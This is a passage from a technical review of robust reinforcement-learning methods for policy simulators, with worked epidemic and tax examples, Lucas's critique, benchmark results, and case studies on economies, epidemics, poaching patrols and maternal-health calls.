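θ̄ is the average marginal cost of robustness, η is a step size and c determines how strongly the rule pulls the limit towards the target. While θ̄ is high, the limit grows slowly or even shrinks. As the policy learns to cope and θ̄ falls, the limit rises. Satheesh and colleagues report that, under various disturbances, returns were on average 24.1 per cent higher than those of non-robust policies and policies trained with fixed or hand-made schedules. The limit settles below the target whenever θ̄ stays above zero, so a team that needs protection up to a particular limit should check where the curriculum stopped.

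### Randomness as a form of robustness

*Entropy regularisation*, the bonus for random choices that steadied the training of Zheng and colleagues' tax planner, leaves the simulator alone. It also provides a kind of robustness, which is easiest to see for a single decision among n actions. Let r(a) be the score of action a, π(a) the probability of choosing it, H(π) the entropy of the choice and α the size of the bonus. Then

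$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)+\alpha H(\pi)=\alpha\log n+\min_{\Delta}\sum_a\pi(a)\big[r(a)-\Delta(a)\big]$$

where the minimum covers all errors Δ for which the average of exp(Δ(a)/α) over the actions is at most 1. The term α log n is a constant, so maximising the score plus the bonus is the same as maximising the worst-case score when an adversary may alter the scores within this set. The adversary lowers the scores of actions the policy favours, but the limit makes large reductions expensive.

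When infections are high, the ministry's score is −30 if it restricts and −31.8 if it stays open. With α = 1, the best policy restricts 86 per cent of the time. The adversary's worst response lowers the score for restricting by 0.54 and raises the score for staying open by 1.26, so both become −30.54. Because the ministry hedges in this way, this adversary can't gain by favouring either action.

That guarantee is exact, but it covers the errors defined by the entropy formula, not those the ministry worries about. If the chance of infections staying high is really 80 per cent, never restricting is the better rule, yet this policy would still restrict in most of the weeks with high infections. Raising α would bring the probabilities of restricting and not restricting closer together, but restricting would always remain more likely. Entropy regularisation adds little computation, so a planner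 may as well use it, but the planner still needs a model of what might be wrong with the simulator.

### When a planner can infer the hidden parameter

Domain randomisation holds each draw fixed for the whole run, while an adversary can change its choice at every step. The difference is large for a planner with memory, which can gradually infer an unknown but fixed level of compliance from how infections respond. *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity* (Mueller, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) shows that this uncertainty shrinks on average over the run and that the policy learns to rely on its estimate, so it is cautious at the start and specialised by the end. This behaviour is appropriate if the parameter is fixed, but dangerous if it can shift during the run.

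Suppose the chance that infections stay high in a week of restrictions is either 40 or 80 per cent. A planner considers the two equally likely at first and assumes the chance never changes. If infections stay high in 12 of 30 weeks of restrictions, the planner then gives the 80 per cent figure a probability of about 1 in 95,000. If compliance then collapses, infections must stay high for 17 more weeks of restrictions in a row before the planner considers 80 per cent the likelier figure.

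An adversary that can change the parameter every week creates the opposite problem, making the policy needlessly cautious because the planner can't learn anything from past weeks. Redrawing the parameter at random every week doesn't solve this either, because good and bad weeks then average out, and uncertainty about the model becomes ordinary week-to-week randomness.

Mueller and colleagues propose a middle course, in which the simulator keeps the current parameter at each step with a high probability and otherwise draws a new one from the same distribution. Old observations gradually become less relevant, so the planner's uncertainty rises and falls with events but doesn't systematically disappear. They call this *stationary ambiguity*. If the ministry's simulator redrew the chance with a probability of 5 per cent a week, the planner would start every week with a probability of at least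 2.5 per cent that the chance is 80 per cent. Five consecutive weeks of infections staying high under restrictions would then be enough to make it favour 80 per cent.

The method also needs a warm-up, a stretch of simulated history that the planner observes before its decisions count. Without one, the planner would be unusually uncertain at the start of each run. A warm-up with a fixed parameter would be worse than none, because the planner would infer the parameter before its first decision.

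In tests on hedging, where a trader offsets the risk of a financial contract, policies trained with occasional redraws of the simulator's parameters stayed robust when market volatility changed. On real market data, they outperformed policies trained with fixed draws. The theory assumes that the trader's actions don't affect prices, but a ministry's restrictions do affect the epidemic. They also determine what the ministry can learn, because once it stops imposing restrictions it gets no further evidence about how well they work. A policy simulator can still redraw its parameters occasionally, but the theory no longer guarantees that uncertainty stays stationary.

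### Training the simulator instead

All these methods accept that the simulator is wrong and try to make the policy cope. The proposal by Dann and colleagues to train the simulator against policies that exploit its errors works from the other side. With V(π, M) for a policy's value in the real world and V(π, M̂) for its value in the simulator, the aim is

$$\min_{\hat M}\ \max_\pi\ \big|V(\pi,M)-V(\pi,\hat M)\big|$$

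A simulator can do well by this standard even if it is inaccurate in ways that don't matter. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A conventional training method would train the simulator to predict the static, even though the static affects no decision.

Searching over all policies takes a lot of computation, so there is also a simpler version. A second network, the critic, learns to tell real transitions from simulated ones, and the simulator learns to make them indistinguishable. But the critic is trained only on situations that appear in the data, so it can miss errors that a policy would exploit elsewhere. The resulting guarantee includes a factor κ, which is at least the ratio of how often a policy visits a situation to how often that situation appears in the data. If a planner uses very short lockdowns in 20 per cent of weeks and they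 make up 0.1 per cent of the data, κ is at least 200 and the guarantee is correspondingly weak. There is no guarantee if the data contain no such lockdowns.

To find the missing situations, Dann and colleagues use ordinary reinforcement learning to search for a policy that exploits the simulator's errors. The learner acts in the real environment, and its reward at each step is the simulator's prediction error. They prove that the simulator's error in evaluating any policy is at most a constant times the best return the learner can achieve. A government could hardly allow this method, because the learner has to experiment in the real environment.

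### Seventeen algorithms on the same tests

Developers have usually tested robust methods on different tasks and disturbances, which makes the results hard to compare. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) brought together 17 robust algorithms and six ordinary ones and tested them under 273 disturbances. Some of the algorithms learn by running a simulator, and others learn from a fixed set of recorded data.

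The tasks are very different from public policy, and none includes people who respond to the policy. They involve the hopper, the half-cheetah and a two-legged walker; robot arms and hands that reach for a target, push an object or open a door; a ball in a maze; a racing car; and a lunar lander. The more advanced tests use a humanoid robot, an arm opening a drawer, and a two-armed robot putting a battery into a computer mouse.

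Robust methods scored higher than ordinary ones on average, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances to 5.1 under the most severe, on a scale where 100 is roughly the score of a strong reference policy. One likely reason is that, in the walking tasks, domain randomisation varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10 per cent in training, while the tests varied them by up to 40 per cent.

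No method performed best under every disturbance. Among those that learn by running a simulator, domain randomisation combined with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with an entropy bonus, did best when the physics changed or actions took effect late. SAC already includes the bonus, so this suggests that explicit randomisation adds protection that the bonus doesn't provide. ATLA-SA, which trains against an adversary that falsifies the robot's observations, did best when the disturbance affected what the robot observed or how it carried out its actions. It was designed only for faulty observations, so a method's stated purpose doesn't reliably predict where it helps. The adversary may not explain all of its advantage, because ATLA-SA also had a memory of the last 100 steps and trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for the ordinary version of its base algorithm.

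Methods that vary or disturb the simulator scored 6.6 points more than their own base algorithms. Methods that learn from recorded data had smaller gains, and which one did best depended on the disturbance. Those that generate possible futures from recorded data gained 2.5 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The smaller gains matter for governments because they have plenty of records and few chances to experiment.

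When Chen and colleagues changed the physics, the timing and the sensors or motor commands at the same time, even the best method of each type scored less than half of what it had scored without disturbances. A real policy would probably also face several errors at once.

In the drawer task, domain randomisation opened the drawer in 99.6 per cent of attempts, matching the best method, but every attempt exceeded the limit on strain to the robot's joints. The other method, which penalises uncertainty about safety, stayed within the limit in 84 per cent of attempts. A planner with a hard limit, such as the number of intensive-care beds, would need to build that limit into the policy's training as well as randomise the simulator.

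### Computation, knowledge and guarantees

The guarantees in the table below describe the solution each method aims for. Training with neural networks may not reach it, as Rawat stresses.

| Method | Extra computation | What the team must supply | Guarantee at the exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Little per run, but the task is harder to learn | Ranges and probabilities for parameters | Best average over the chosen models |
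| EPOpt | Most runs don't enter the update | The same, plus the share of worst runs | Best average over the worst models |
| One adversary | A second learner, often longer training | What the adversary may change, and by how much | Best worst case within those limits |
| Adversary population | More memory, similar running time to one adversary | The same, plus the number of adversaries | No stronger than with one adversary |
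| KL curriculum | An extra network to estimate θ | A target limit and a pace | Best worst case within the limit reached |
| Entropy regularisation | Almost none | The size of the bonus | Protection against one specific set of score errors |
| Occasional redraws | A warm-up in every run | Ranges, probabilities and how often parameters shift | Uncertainty doesn't fade, if actions don't affect the process |
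| Training the simulator | A second learner | New real-world data | A bound on the simulator's error, if the data cover what policies do |

For a team that already has a policy simulator, domain randomisation is the sensible first step. It needs only a few lines of code around the existing training loop, and it did as well as more complex methods in many of these tests. If the uncertain quantity can change during a run, as compliance can, redrawing it occasionally within the run takes little extra work. Training against an adversary is worthwhile mainly when the team can say how large the simulator's errors might be but not which errors are likely. The team should then test the policy against adversaries that were not used in training.

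## What if people respond differently than the simulator assumes?

Robust planning usually assumes that the uncertain numbers in a simulator have fixed but unknown true values. The health ministry doesn't know whether infections stay high under restrictions 50 or 80 per cent of the time, but the true figure is assumed to be the same whichever rule it adopts. This assumption can fail when the number describes human behaviour, because people form expectations about the rule and act on them.

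### Lucas's objection

In 1976, Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that the large economic models of the time could forecast well and still be useless for comparing policies. They predicted next year's economy from this year's, the government's measures, and a list of fixed numbers, such as the share of extra income that households spend. Those numbers summarise decisions, which depend partly on what people expect the government to do. Lucas therefore let the numbers vary with the policy:

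$$y_{t+1}=F\big(y_t,\,x_t,\,\theta(\lambda),\,\varepsilon_t\big),\qquad x_t=G(y_t,\lambda,\eta_t)$$

Here y is the state of the economy, x is the government's measures, and ε and η are random shocks. The government chooses x by a rule with parameters λ, and θ(λ) describes how people behave under that rule. In reinforcement learning, λ would be the weights of the planner's neural network. Training changes λ millions of times, but an ordinary simulator keeps θ fixed at the value that fit past data.

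As Rawat explains, economists use "model" to mean preferences, beliefs, constraints and a notion of equilibrium, while reinforcement-learning researchers use it to mean transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probabilities already reflect people's decisions, so a planner that takes the probabilities as given also takes those decisions as given.

Lucas's example of a tax credit for new equipment shows how large the error can be. Let p be the chance that a credit now in force is still there next year, and q the chance that an absent credit returns. The extra capital that firms want when the credit comes on is proportional to

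$$1+r+(q-p)(1-\delta)$$

where r is the cost of capital and δ is the yearly depreciation rate. Lucas used 14 and 15 per cent. For a credit that firms consider permanent (p = 1, q = 0), the expression equals 0.29. For one that lasts a year and returns after five years on average (p = 0, q = 0.2), it equals 1.31, about 4.5 times as much, because firms rush to buy while the credit lasts. Lucas assumed that firms adjust within a year and expected a somewhat smaller ratio with realistic delays.

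Suppose a team estimates how people respond to a permanent credit, then trains a planner that may switch the credit on and off. Even a wide uncertainty set, running from half the estimate to double it, would leave out how people respond to the planner's rule for switching the credit. Checking the simulator's forecasts wouldn't expose the problem, since they could be accurate for as long as the permanent credit stayed in place.

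Lucas thought that outsiders could predict how people would respond to a policy only if the outsiders and those people understood it in roughly the same way. When policy changes follow no announced pattern, people learn about them gradually, perhaps largely as extra noise. This is a problem for learned policies. A neural network that sets taxes is a fixed rule, but taxpayers who can't predict what it will do next may respond as if there were no rule.

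### When a rule changes its own environment

In *performative reinforcement learning*, the transition probabilities or rewards depend on the policy in use. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises J(π, M(π)), its return in the environment M(π) that it brings about.

Suppose the public tires of restrictions as the ministry imposes them more often. If the ministry imposes restrictions in a share x of high-infection weeks, chosen at random, the chance that infections stay high under restrictions is 40 + 40x per cent. The nominal 50 per cent comes from a period when an earlier government imposed restrictions in a quarter of such weeks.

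A cautious team might allow for a chance anywhere from 45 to 55 per cent. Its robust planner would restrict whenever infections are high, which guarantees a return of at least −31.6 from the high state if the chance stays in that range. Once people had adjusted to this rule, the chance would be 80 per cent and the return would be −42.9.

| Rule when infections are high | Share of weeks restricted | Resulting chance | Return |
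|---|---|---|---|
| Robust over 45–55% | 100% | 80% | −42.9 |
| Robust over 40–80% | 0% | 40%, if restrictions came | −37.5 |
| Performatively stable | 75% | 70% | −37.5 |
| Performatively optimal | 35% | 54% | −34.6 |

Widening the set to 40–80 per cent covers every figure that any rule could produce, but the planner still doesn't find the best rule. It evaluates occasional restrictions at 80 per cent, a figure that only constant restrictions would cause, so it never restricts.

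Retraining on new data can make the planner alternate between policies. After constant restrictions, the chance in the data is 80 per cent, so the retrained planner stops restricting. If public patience then recovers and a trial reveals it, the next planner restricts every time again. A *performatively stable* policy ends this cycle because it is a best choice in the environment it creates. In this example, the stable policy is to restrict in 75 per cent of high weeks, which makes the chance 70 per cent and leaves the ministry indifferent between its two measures. But this policy does no better than never restricting, so retraining can settle on a poor policy. If the public reacted less, so that constant restrictions raised the chance only to 60 per cent, constant restrictions would themselves be stable.

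Two-level learning handles this dependence by letting simulated people respond to each policy the planner tries. *ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to agent-based models in general, whose hand-written behavioural rules are open to Lucas's objection. Its simulated households observe the tax parameters and learn to behave under many different values, so they can adjust to a new schedule without retraining. In a version of the TaxAI economy, a planner trained with such households raised welfare well above its level without taxes. The households worked less, consumed more and saved a smaller share. However, the modellers still choose the households' goals.

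### Taxpayers who are slightly irrational

Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *ERMAS*, trained a planner to do well even when people's goals or competence differ from the simulator's. The work came out in 2023, with a new method and theory, as *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*. Its objective is

$$\max_{x_0}\ \min_{x\in X(x_0)}\ u_0(x_0,x)$$

where x₀ is the planner's policy, u₀ is its score, and x is what everybody else does. The set X(x₀) contains the plausible responses to that particular policy, so it changes whenever the policy does. This repairs the main weakness of a set that a team fixes in advance.

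The difficulty is deciding which responses are plausible. In an *equilibrium*, nobody can gain by changing their own behaviour alone. In an *approximate equilibrium*, nobody can gain more than a small amount ε this way. The amount a person could gain this way is called their regret, which is different from the planner's regret in the minimax criterion.

A small game in the paper's appendix, recast here as a tax example, shows why even tiny lapses in rationality matter. A bold tax schedule earns the treasury 100 if a taxpayer reports honestly and 50 if not, while a cautious one earns 99 either way. Under both schedules, the taxpayer gets 100 from reporting honestly and 99 from hiding income. The bold schedule earns the treasury 1 more if the taxpayer is perfectly rational, but if the taxpayer might overlook a difference of 1, the treasury could get 50 instead of 100.

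Zhao and colleagues also let people coordinate. In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a shared signal, such as advice from the same accountant, may guide everybody's choices. Each person decides whether to follow the signal before seeing it, and no fixed alternative would pay better on average. With x as the joint distribution of everybody's actions, the approximate version requires

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim x}[u_i(a)]+\varepsilon\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{a\sim x}[u_i(\tilde a_i,a_{-i})]$$

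for every person i and every fixed action ãᵢ, where a₋ᵢ stands for what the others do. This set includes the equilibria in which people choose independently, so planning for its worst member is at least as cautious.

### How to find the worst response

A tax schedule can have infinitely many equilibria, and finding the worst one for the planner is NP-hard in general. For some objectives, even finding an equilibrium worse than the planner's best one is NP-hard. The results of ordinary training reflect whichever equilibrium the simulated people happen to reach, and may therefore be far too optimistic.

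*Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* shows that the search becomes manageable in *smooth games*. Take a current pattern of behaviour x and any alternative x*. Let each person in turn switch to their part of x* while all the others stay with x, and add up the costs to the people who switch. In a smooth game, with C as total cost, this sum is never more than λC(x*) + μC(x). (This λ is unrelated to Lucas's.) In equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so C(x) can't exceed the sum either, which gives

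$$C(x)\ \le\ \lambda\,C(x^*)+\mu\,C(x)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad C(x)\ \le\ \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\,C(x^*)$$

The ratio λ/(1−μ), written ρ, limits how much worse selfish behaviour can be than the best coordinated plan.

The search uses *no-regret dynamics*, in which simulated people play the game repeatedly and shift towards actions that would have earned them higher rewards against what the others did. In the long run, none of them could have earned more than a negligible amount extra per round by always taking the same action. This is the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the record of their joint play approaches such an equilibrium. The algorithm steers them towards a harmful equilibrium by also rewarding them for harming the planner.

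The theorem guarantees an approximate equilibrium that does at least 1/ρ of the greatest possible damage to the planner, apart from a small error. The time needed to find it grows only polynomially with the size of the game. For drivers choosing among roads whose delays rise in proportion to traffic, the equilibrium does at least 40 per cent of the greatest possible damage, so a planner tested against it could still face an outcome 2.5 times as damaging. The guarantee also requires the game to remain smooth when everybody's only goal is to hurt the planner, which the paper doesn't prove for the tax economy.

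In the tax economy, no-regret learning would be too slow, so Zhao and colleagues replaced it with ordinary deep reinforcement learning. Training repeats four steps:

1. Estimate each taxpayer's regret under the current tax policy.
2. Give a taxpayer's own reward more weight if the regret exceeds ε, and less if it is below ε.
3. Train the taxpayers on the weighted mixture of their own reward and damage to the planner.
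4. Update the tax policy against these taxpayers.

The mixture is (w·uᵢ − u₀)/(1 + w), where uᵢ is the taxpayer's own reward, u₀ is the planner's reward and w is the weight on uᵢ. With w = 9, 90 per cent of the weight goes to the taxpayer's own reward and 10 per cent to lowering the planner's. In a test game with two players and a passive planner, raising ε moved the players away from the only equilibrium and lowered the planner's reward, as intended. With fixed weights, the method missed some of these responses.

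### Results in a matrix game

The first full test was a game between a planner and three other players, with seven actions each and randomly generated payoffs. Each planner trained against one type of player and then faced newly trained players of other types. Hostile players subtract a multiple Q of the planner's reward from their own. Risk-averse players value additional reward less as they accumulate it, and η sets how much less.

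| Planner trained against | Original | Hostile, Q = 0.25 | Hostile, Q = 1 | Risk-averse, η = 0.05 | Risk-averse, η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original players | 104 | −6 | −232 | 383 | 352 |
| Hostile, Q = 0.25 | 143 | 65 | −191 | 236 | 292 |
| Hostile, Q = 1 | 131 | −23 | −47 | 286 | 290 |
| Risk-averse, η = 0.05 | −20 | −112 | −222 | 404 | 464 |
| Risk-averse, η = 0.2 | −53 | −150 | −283 | 465 | 358 |
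| Worst responses, ε = −10 | 227 | 49 | −137 | 265 | 292 |
| Worst responses, ε = 50 | 221 | 48 | −53 | 460 | 481 |

The planner with ε = 50 came within its margin of error of the best score in every column, although it trained only with the original players' rewards. No planner that prepared for a single alternative type did nearly as well in all the columns. The margins are wide, however, at 81 points either way for the score of 221. The team also trained 20 versions for each method and kept the ten that did best in a validation environment.

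### Results in the tax economy

The second test used the four-person economy of the original AI Economist. The planner maximised the product of equality and total income. Risk aversion, η, determines how quickly extra income loses value to the simulated taxpayers, and was set to 0.23. The team then froze each tax policy and trained new taxpayers from scratch, with either different risk aversion or much noisier behaviour. The entropy bonus α, which controls the noise, was 0.025 in the original training.

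| Tax policy | Original taxpayers | Risk aversion 0.11 | Risk aversion 0.19 | Risk aversion 0.27 | Entropy bonus 0.25 | Entropy bonus 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 326 | 527 | 427 | 162 | 248 | 112 |
| US federal rates, 2018 | 335 | 637 | 497 | 150 | 270 | 121 |
| Saez's formula | 381 | 597 | 487 | 189 | 265 | 127 |
| Original AI Economist | 386 | 628 | 515 | 123 | 267 | 129 |
| Trained on the tested type | 386 | 683 | 543 | 137 | 263 | 135 |
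| Robust planner | 375 | 646 | 514 | 164 | 266 | 131 |

With the original taxpayers, the robust planner achieved 3 per cent less welfare than the original AI Economist. Its main advantage came when risk aversion rose to 0.27, where it scored a third more. Saez's formula scored higher still, and having no taxes did almost as well. In the other tests, the two learned planners scored within 3 per cent of each other.

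The paper describes the robust planner as within standard error of the best policy for every type of taxpayer, but its numbers support this at most for the original type. At η = 0.11, for example, the robust planner scored 646 ± 6, while the best policy scored 683. That comparison is demanding because the best policy was trained on exactly those taxpayers. But at η = 0.27, the best policy was Saez's formula, which had no such advantage.

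The often-quoted welfare gain of 15 per cent doesn't show what robust training adds. Neither version's abstract gives the baseline, but in the 2023 table the figure is the gain over having no taxes, with the original taxpayers (welfare of 375 against 326). The original AI Economist gained 18 per cent by the same measure.

The two versions' results also differ. In *ERMAS*, the 2021 version, the robust planner beat the ordinary one even with the original taxpayers, but in the 2023 version it did slightly worse. In *ERMAS*, the ordinary planner also did worse than Saez's formula whenever η fell below 0.22, but in the 2023 table it did better at both 0.19 and 0.11. The method changed between versions, so the results needn't match, but the differences make the earlier results weaker evidence.

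Both lack a comparison with a simple form of domain randomisation. Zhao and colleagues tried domain randomisation in a small game by adding noise to 2,304 separate reward values, found no meaningful benefit, and judged it impractical for the tax economy. But the tax tests of risk aversion vary only one number, η. Drawing it at random between 0.11 and 0.27 during training would have been much easier, and a fairer comparison.

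### Would people really respond that badly?

In the worst response within ε, taxpayers deliberately give up a little of their own well-being in whatever way hurts the treasury most. Real mistakes are rarely the most damaging ones possible. When taxpayers' responses were merely noisy, the robust planner did about as well as the ordinary one, so training for the worst case added little protection against careless mistakes.

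The method's advantage is that nobody has to list the possible mistakes. But someone has to choose a sensible ε, and the theory helps less with this than it seems to. If a team's estimates of people's payoffs may be wrong by up to γ, the team may underrate the option people choose by γ and overrate the alternative by γ. So ε must be at least 2γ, plus whatever people lose through poor decisions. The paper's formula doubles the allowance for poor decisions instead of the one for payoff errors, and uses the larger of the two allowances instead of their sum, so it can give too small a value.

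The formula has the opposite problem for people who plan ahead strategically. Their allowance is the largest possible payoff divided by one minus their discount factor. When the discount factor is 0.5 or more, the allowance is at least as large as any regret they could have, so every possible behaviour counts as plausible.

The experiments don't show how to choose ε either. The robust tax planner used ε = −30. Taken literally, this requires current behaviour to beat every alternative by 30, which is impossible when people choose independently. Since the algorithm works with rough estimates of regret, ε was in effect a tuning setting. An official therefore can't tell from the tax results how much irrationality the policy withstands, or how much of its performance comes from anticipating sabotage.

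Even if everybody is perfectly rational, a policy can have several equilibria. Suppose one tax schedule leads to welfare of either 100 or 20, depending on what taxpayers expect of each other, and another always leads to 60. A worst-case planner picks the second. If the government could bring about the good equilibrium by explaining the first schedule clearly, that choice would give up 40 points of welfare. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast citizens' responses must be open with them about policy, and this openness might also help citizens coordinate. A team can at least search for the best and worst equilibrium of each schedule and show officials how much welfare differs between them.

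Citizens may also doubt the model. A *robust Markov game* represents this by giving every participant an uncertainty set, and each tries to maximise their own worst-case return. In equilibrium, nobody can improve their own worst case by acting differently. Participants can prepare for incompatible futures. For example, a treasury may plan for a boom in tax avoidance while households save for a recession, even if the two could not happen together. Zhao and colleagues instead study one-sided robustness, in which only the planner is cautious. The framework of Evans and colleagues can represent the reverse, in which simulated people learn to cope with an outer learner that changes the economy to hurt them. The appropriate version depends on how citizens behave. If households save more because they distrust forecasts, a simulator that leaves this out will overestimate how much a tax cut increases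 spending.

### Learning behaviour from records

Instead of assuming people's goals, a simulator can copy what people do. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) trained neural networks to imitate the spending and working hours of American households in survey data from 2014 to 2018. On data from 2020 to 2024, the predicted and actual distributions of spending overlapped by 94.9 per cent, and those of working hours by 78 per cent.

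The match is much weaker for changes in behaviour, which matter most for judging a policy. Each prediction starts from the household's own earlier spending or hours, so it gets part of the level right without predicting any change. The networks accounted for roughly 22 per cent of the variation in individual spending changes and 11 per cent for hours. Their typical errors were 0.88 and 0.94 of the spread in the actual changes, where predicting the average change for everybody would score about 1. When household income fell, the predicted median drop in spending was more than twice the actual one. Only 7 per cent of predictions were for zero hours of work, compared with 24 per cent of respondents who worked none, a serious gap for anyone studying how taxes affect the decision to work.

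These households react when their circumstances change, but their decision rules stay fixed in Mi and colleagues' experiments with alternative policies. If a government announced a temporary tax cut, they would respond to the extra income much as households responded to extra income in the past, whether or not that income was temporary. Lucas's tax-credit example describes the same mistake. The full simulation also missed the fall in output in 2020. When a language model used the simulation to choose tax policies during an epidemic, simulated GDP was 10.3 per cent higher than when it chose without it, but this result also depends on households' decision rules staying fixed.

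Simulated citizens built from language models, such as the workers in Karten and colleagues' *LLM Economist*, avoid one of these limits. A modeller can describe a new policy to them in words, including when it will end, so they can in principle anticipate it. Testing whether they do so as people would requires comparing their predictions with how behaviour changed after an actual reform; a realistic spread of incomes or opinions isn't enough. The reform should be more recent than the model's training data, because a language model that has read about the outcome could reproduce it without being good at predicting the effects of a new reform.

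## Has robust training helped in social simulations?

Few researchers have tested robust training in simulated societies, and their tests cover very different decisions, from running an economy to choosing which mothers should get a phone call. The results are mostly favourable. But most teams tested their policies against the same kinds of error they had used in training, and the published field trials compared only ordinary policies, not robust ones.

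### A simulated economy with an adversary

Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used an agent-based model of an economy with households, firms, a central bank and a government. Policies from ordinary reinforcement learning became noticeably less effective after small changes to the model. The team then tried several forms of adversarial training, in which an adversary changes the simulator to make the policy fail. The resulting policies held up better under both the kinds of change used in training and other kinds.

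The result for unfamiliar changes matters more, because a government can't know in advance which of its model's assumptions are wrong. It is also the most encouraging result so far for social simulators. Rajeswaran and colleagues saw something similar with a one-legged robot, which was trained with a fixed body mass but coped when the mass changed.

It is hard to tell how much protection the method gives. Neither the paper's abstract nor Agrawal's summary of the project gives figures for the initial drops, the gains from adversarial training, or the performance lost to robustness when the model is right. The experiments also all used the same macroeconomic model. Hinterlang and Tänzer found that the ranking of rules could change in models with different equations, and nobody seems to have tested a robustly trained planner in a similar way.

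### An epidemic with faulty measurements and orders

Venugopalan and colleagues tested their epidemic planner, Neetyabhas, in a 100-day simulation. Each week, the planner chooses when to start and end a lockdown and the vaccination of three age groups. The researchers compared four versions each of two standard learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3: an ordinary version, one trained with distorted orders, one that keeps a range of estimates of how good each action is, and one that combines both protections.

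In the versions with distorted orders, an adversary controls a small share α of each decision:

$$a=(1-\alpha)\,b+\alpha\,\bar b$$

Here b is the planner's order, b̄ is the adversary's, and a is the resulting action. If the planner orders a lockdown to start immediately, the adversary orders it to start on day 7, and α is 0.1, the lockdown starts 0.7 days late. The experiments also used noise levels of 0, 3 or 5 per cent to simulate errors in measurements and in carrying out orders.

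Such noise is different from uncertainty about how the epidemic works. Suppose the planner counts 105 infections when there are 100. If the errors are independent, next week's count may be too low, and over time the errors roughly cancel out. Now suppose the counts are exact, but infections grow by 12 per cent a day instead of the 10 per cent in the simulator. After 30 days, the real outbreak is 30 times its original size, while the simulated one is only 17 times. This error is the same in every training run, so the planner learns to act too late. Neetyabhas keeps numbers like the growth rate fixed in training.

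The robust versions did better only when there was more noise, on a measure that adds up the peaks of infections, hospital cases, deaths and poverty, and their variation between runs. The team also tested five scenarios with different supplies of masks and vaccines, and a robust version came first in every one. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because six of the eight algorithms were robust. If all eight were equally good and luck decided the winners, a robust version would still win all five scenarios about 24 per cent of the time. Four different robust versions won at least one scenario, so none was consistently best. The paper's tables of vaccination dates for two of the scenarios are identical in all 54 entries, probably because of a copying error.

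The ranking changes with the measure. Ordinary TD3 had the steadiest rewards during training and the smallest long-term drops in performance, while DDPG with both protections had the smallest short-term drops. A companion paper, *Domain-Driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Deshkar and colleagues, 2025), ranked the same eight algorithms on five other measures. When there were enough good masks for 80 per cent of the population, DDPG trained with distorted orders came seventh, although Venugopalan and colleagues name it the best algorithm for that scenario. DDPG trained this way had a median reward of 1.91 in test runs, compared with 2.90 for ordinary DDPG.

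Ordinary TD3 came first in that ranking, but two of the five measures count how many situations an algorithm visited during training, which doesn't benefit the population. On the other three, TD3 with both protections did better than ordinary TD3, so the ranking doesn't show that robustness was harmful. When good masks were scarce, DDPG trained with distorted orders came first.

Where the robust versions did help, the reason may be exploration rather than robustness. Venugopalan and colleagues suggest that the extra noise made these algorithms explore more, and so learn better policies. *Dynamic Noises of Multi-Agent Environments Can Improve Generalization* (2022) also links noise in agent-based simulations to policies that work in new environments. Separating the two explanations would require giving the ordinary algorithms just as much exploration.

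### Patrols against poachers

Other researchers have dealt directly with uncertainty about how people behave. Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, planned ranger patrols using data from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. Their planner divides a limited amount of patrol effort among small areas of the park, such as one-kilometre squares, and tries to have as much wildlife as possible left at the end. In their model, the chance p that poachers set a snare in square i depends on last period's patrols:

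$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=z_i+\beta\,a_i+\eta\sum_{j\text{ near }i}a_j$$

Here z is the square's attractiveness to poachers, and a is the earlier patrol effort. A negative β means patrols deter poachers from returning to the same square, and a positive η means patrols push them into neighbouring ones.

Each uncertain parameter has a range, and the planner looks for the patrol plan with the smallest maximum regret. There are too many plans and parameter values to list, so the team uses a method called *double oracle*, which builds up a short list of each:

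1. Start with a few simple patrol plans and one set of parameters.
2. Solve a game in which one player picks a plan to keep regret low and the other picks parameters to make it high. Each player may choose at random among the options found so far.
3. Train a new plan that does well against the other player's current mixture of parameters, and search for new parameters that cause the most regret for the current mixture of plans.
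4. Add both to the lists and repeat until neither player gains much from a new option.

The search for parameters is the hardest part, because the algorithm has to learn the best plan for them while they are still changing.

Xu and colleagues evaluated the method on the park's historical data, which include 138,000 GPS positions from seven years of patrols. But these records can't show how poachers would have responded to patrols that never took place, so the fitted model has to predict their response.

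The model itself may have cause and effect reversed. When it includes the adjoining squares, the estimates are −0.098 for β and 0.696 for η. If both refer to the same units of effort, one more unit lowers the odds of poaching in a square by 9 per cent and doubles them in each adjoining one. Patrols would then increase poaching attempts overall. Xu and colleagues interpret the positive η as poachers moving elsewhere, but it could also arise because rangers patrol near places where they already expect poaching. The planning model assumes that η is positive, so it excludes the possibility that patrols don't displace poachers.

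### Which mothers should get a call?

ARMMAN, an Indian charity, sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. About 38 per cent stop listening. Health workers can phone mothers to encourage them to keep listening, but there are only tens of workers for hundreds of thousands of women.

Researchers model this choice as a *restless multi-armed bandit*. Each mother is an "arm" with her own small Markov decision process, and the planner can act on only a few arms each week. The problem is "restless" because mothers may start or stop listening whether or not anyone calls them. The usual solution gives each mother a score called the Whittle index:

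$$W(s)=\min\{\lambda: Q(s,\text{call},\lambda)=Q(s,\text{no call},\lambda)\}$$

Q is a mother's expected future listening minus a penalty of λ for every call. Her index is the value of λ at which calling and not calling her have the same Q. Health workers call the mothers with the highest indices.

The index depends on transition probabilities that are hard to estimate. The effect of a call is especially hard to estimate because few mothers in the records received one. *Restless and Uncertain* (Killian, Xu and colleagues, 2021) therefore gives each probability an interval and adapts the double-oracle method to minimise the maximum regret.

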